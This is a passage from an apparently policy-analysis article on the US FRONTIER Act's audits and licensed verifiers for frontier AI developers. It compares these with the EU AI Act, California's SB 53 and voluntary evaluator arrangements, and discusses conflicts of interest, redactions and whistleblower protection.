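The first is a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It applies to developers that, over three years, have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor has access to all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

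A company can pass that audit by following a weak framework. The bill therefore adds a second check for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a "licensed independent verification organization" to judge whether their safety measures are good enough, including for models they use only internally. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would license these verifiers and could revoke their licences.

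The rules on where the verifier's findings go are the best part of the bill. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the under secretary and the company at the same time, so managers cannot soften it first. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, which also goes to the government. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development or use for 45 days, or for 90 days after a formal finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Because the secretary decides whether to stop the work, the verifier stays out of management.

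The company can redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety from the public version of the report, but it must describe and justify each kind of redaction. If the attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary can read the full report privately and rule on it. None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's current evaluators can ask a neutral party to rule on a redaction.

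Verifiers would apply a weak standard, because the bill calls a risk acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a company expects a model to bring benefits worth $500 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance that it causes a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $400 billion, so the model would pass if the bill were read literally. Regulations might rule out that reading, but the company would have a strong incentive to give a high estimate of the benefits.

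### Who would pick and pay the verifiers

The company would choose a verifier from the licensed list and pay that verifier itself. This resembles Britain's skilled person reviews, except that an AI developer would need its verifier permanently.

Suppose a verifier has four equally profitable clients. If it criticizes one, it loses that client, but if it is caught being lenient, it loses its licence and all four. Leniency is therefore more profitable unless the chance of being caught is above one in four. With 100 clients the threshold would be 1 percent, and with a single client leniency would always be more profitable. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need a verifier, so each verifier would have few clients, and the threat of losing its licence would deter it much less than Linda DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms suggests. The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune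 from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so they would not have to fear large damages.

The sponsors seem to have recognized part of the problem. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government study of whether the verifiers are really independent. It also lets the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. If a different verifier did this often and without warning, it would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't say how often these assessments should happen, and an under secretary with a small staff might rarely order one.

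Letting the under secretary assign the verifier and collect the fee would remove more of the pressure. The bill already has the government charge large developers for the cost of registering them, so collecting another fee would not be a big change.

### Where the bill stands

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a package that could include it, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about state law. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. In their summary, the sponsors name SB 53 among the laws this provision targets. Those subjects do not include protection against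 retaliation, so SB 53's rules for staff might survive, but the sponsors do not say so in the summary.

On November 19 Trahan published a new outline that would leave in force any state law stricter than the federal one, but she had not published the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and a bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

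CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, the first time it has backed a federal requirement of this kind. Its support is welcome, but the requirement is less threatening to a company that would choose and pay its own verifier than to one that would have a verifier assigned to it.

### What the law already requires

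The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require outside evaluation. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, independent outside evaluators should test a model before its release, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while so few organizations can do the work, but it gives companies a reason not to search very hard.

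The developer chooses these evaluators and reports to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. Since August 2026, the Commission has had stronger powers of its own. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. No American authority has a comparable standing power over frontier models.

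SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require an audit. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, with a new state office to supervise developers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the group that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, argues that such laws leave companies "grading their own homework". The criticism is fair, but a state can now punish false public statements about safety, and insiders can report them.

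| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider sees | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Whatever the two agree | A committee of the company's directors |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The company | Everything reasonably necessary | The company first, then the government and, in redacted form, the public |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The company, from a government list | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | The government and the company together, then the public in redacted form |
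| EU code of practice | The company | "Appropriate" access | The AI Office, and the public in summary at most |
| EU AI Act, Commission's own evaluation | The Commission | What the Commission demands | The Commission |

### Arguments for each approach

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that AI changes too fast for specific tests to be written into law. A list of tests enacted in 2025 would already be outdated. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the idea, wants verifiers to compete at improving their methods while the government judges them by results. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that private specialists have more expertise and capacity than a government department. This is probably right, since the few people who can interpret a dangerous-capability test can earn far more outside government.

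The weakness is that verifiers would compete on winning customers as well as on accuracy, as New York's garages did, so who chooses the verifier matters more than how many there are. A shortage would cause a different problem. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuse warns that if only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, the wait will effectively ban newer developers.

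If government examiners audited AI developers, the developers would no longer be their auditors' customers. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and thinks outside audits alone are not enough, according to amuse. A developer could not drop a government examiner or limit the examiner to one training run. The examiner could also compare companies openly, which METR avoided doing in its report on four of them, and use secret intelligence about who is trying to steal a model.

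But an examiner answers to whoever runs the government. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology. A president with that view could appoint lenient examiners, or cut their budget, as his administration did with the audit regulator. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration was not publishing its rules for frontier models. Examiners with legal power may also fail to use it in time, as bank examiners did after finding many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems.

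The administration has considered an intermediate option, an independent regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The industry would supply the money and much of the expertise, which would help with staffing, but it would also have a good deal of influence over the rules.

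The strongest argument for voluntary arrangements is that they already exist. METR started work inside Anthropic about a month after the company's chief executive proposed it, and had access to internal tools, which no American law required. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and gives developers up to a year after the first licence to hire one. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, some assessments might not start until late 2028, about five major model releases later. Rugaber and colleagues report that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord leaves room for companies to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities. A company that volunteers may also show an evaluator things that its lawyers would withhold if the audit were compulsory.

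This argument is strongest for a company that wants to know about its problems, and much weaker for one that has just discovered something embarrassing, which can narrow the scope or end the arrangement. It doesn't apply to companies that never volunteer. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the harm from unsafe decisions falls on the public.

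Compulsory audits and voluntary access can also support each other. A law could set a minimum, such as simultaneous reports to the government and a neutral judge for redactions, and leave companies free to offer more, as Anthropic has. Companies might then offer only the minimum, but the law would probably be worth that risk. Most developers in the United States are not currently required to have any audit, and evaluators can get better terms only if the company agrees.

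Neither kind of arrangement would work well without protection for staff. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier interview employees, but it does not prohibit punishing them for what they say. One added sentence could make a conversation with a licensed verifier count as a protected report. Without that protection, an engineer at OpenAI who remembers October 2026 would have good reason to answer only what the verifier asks.
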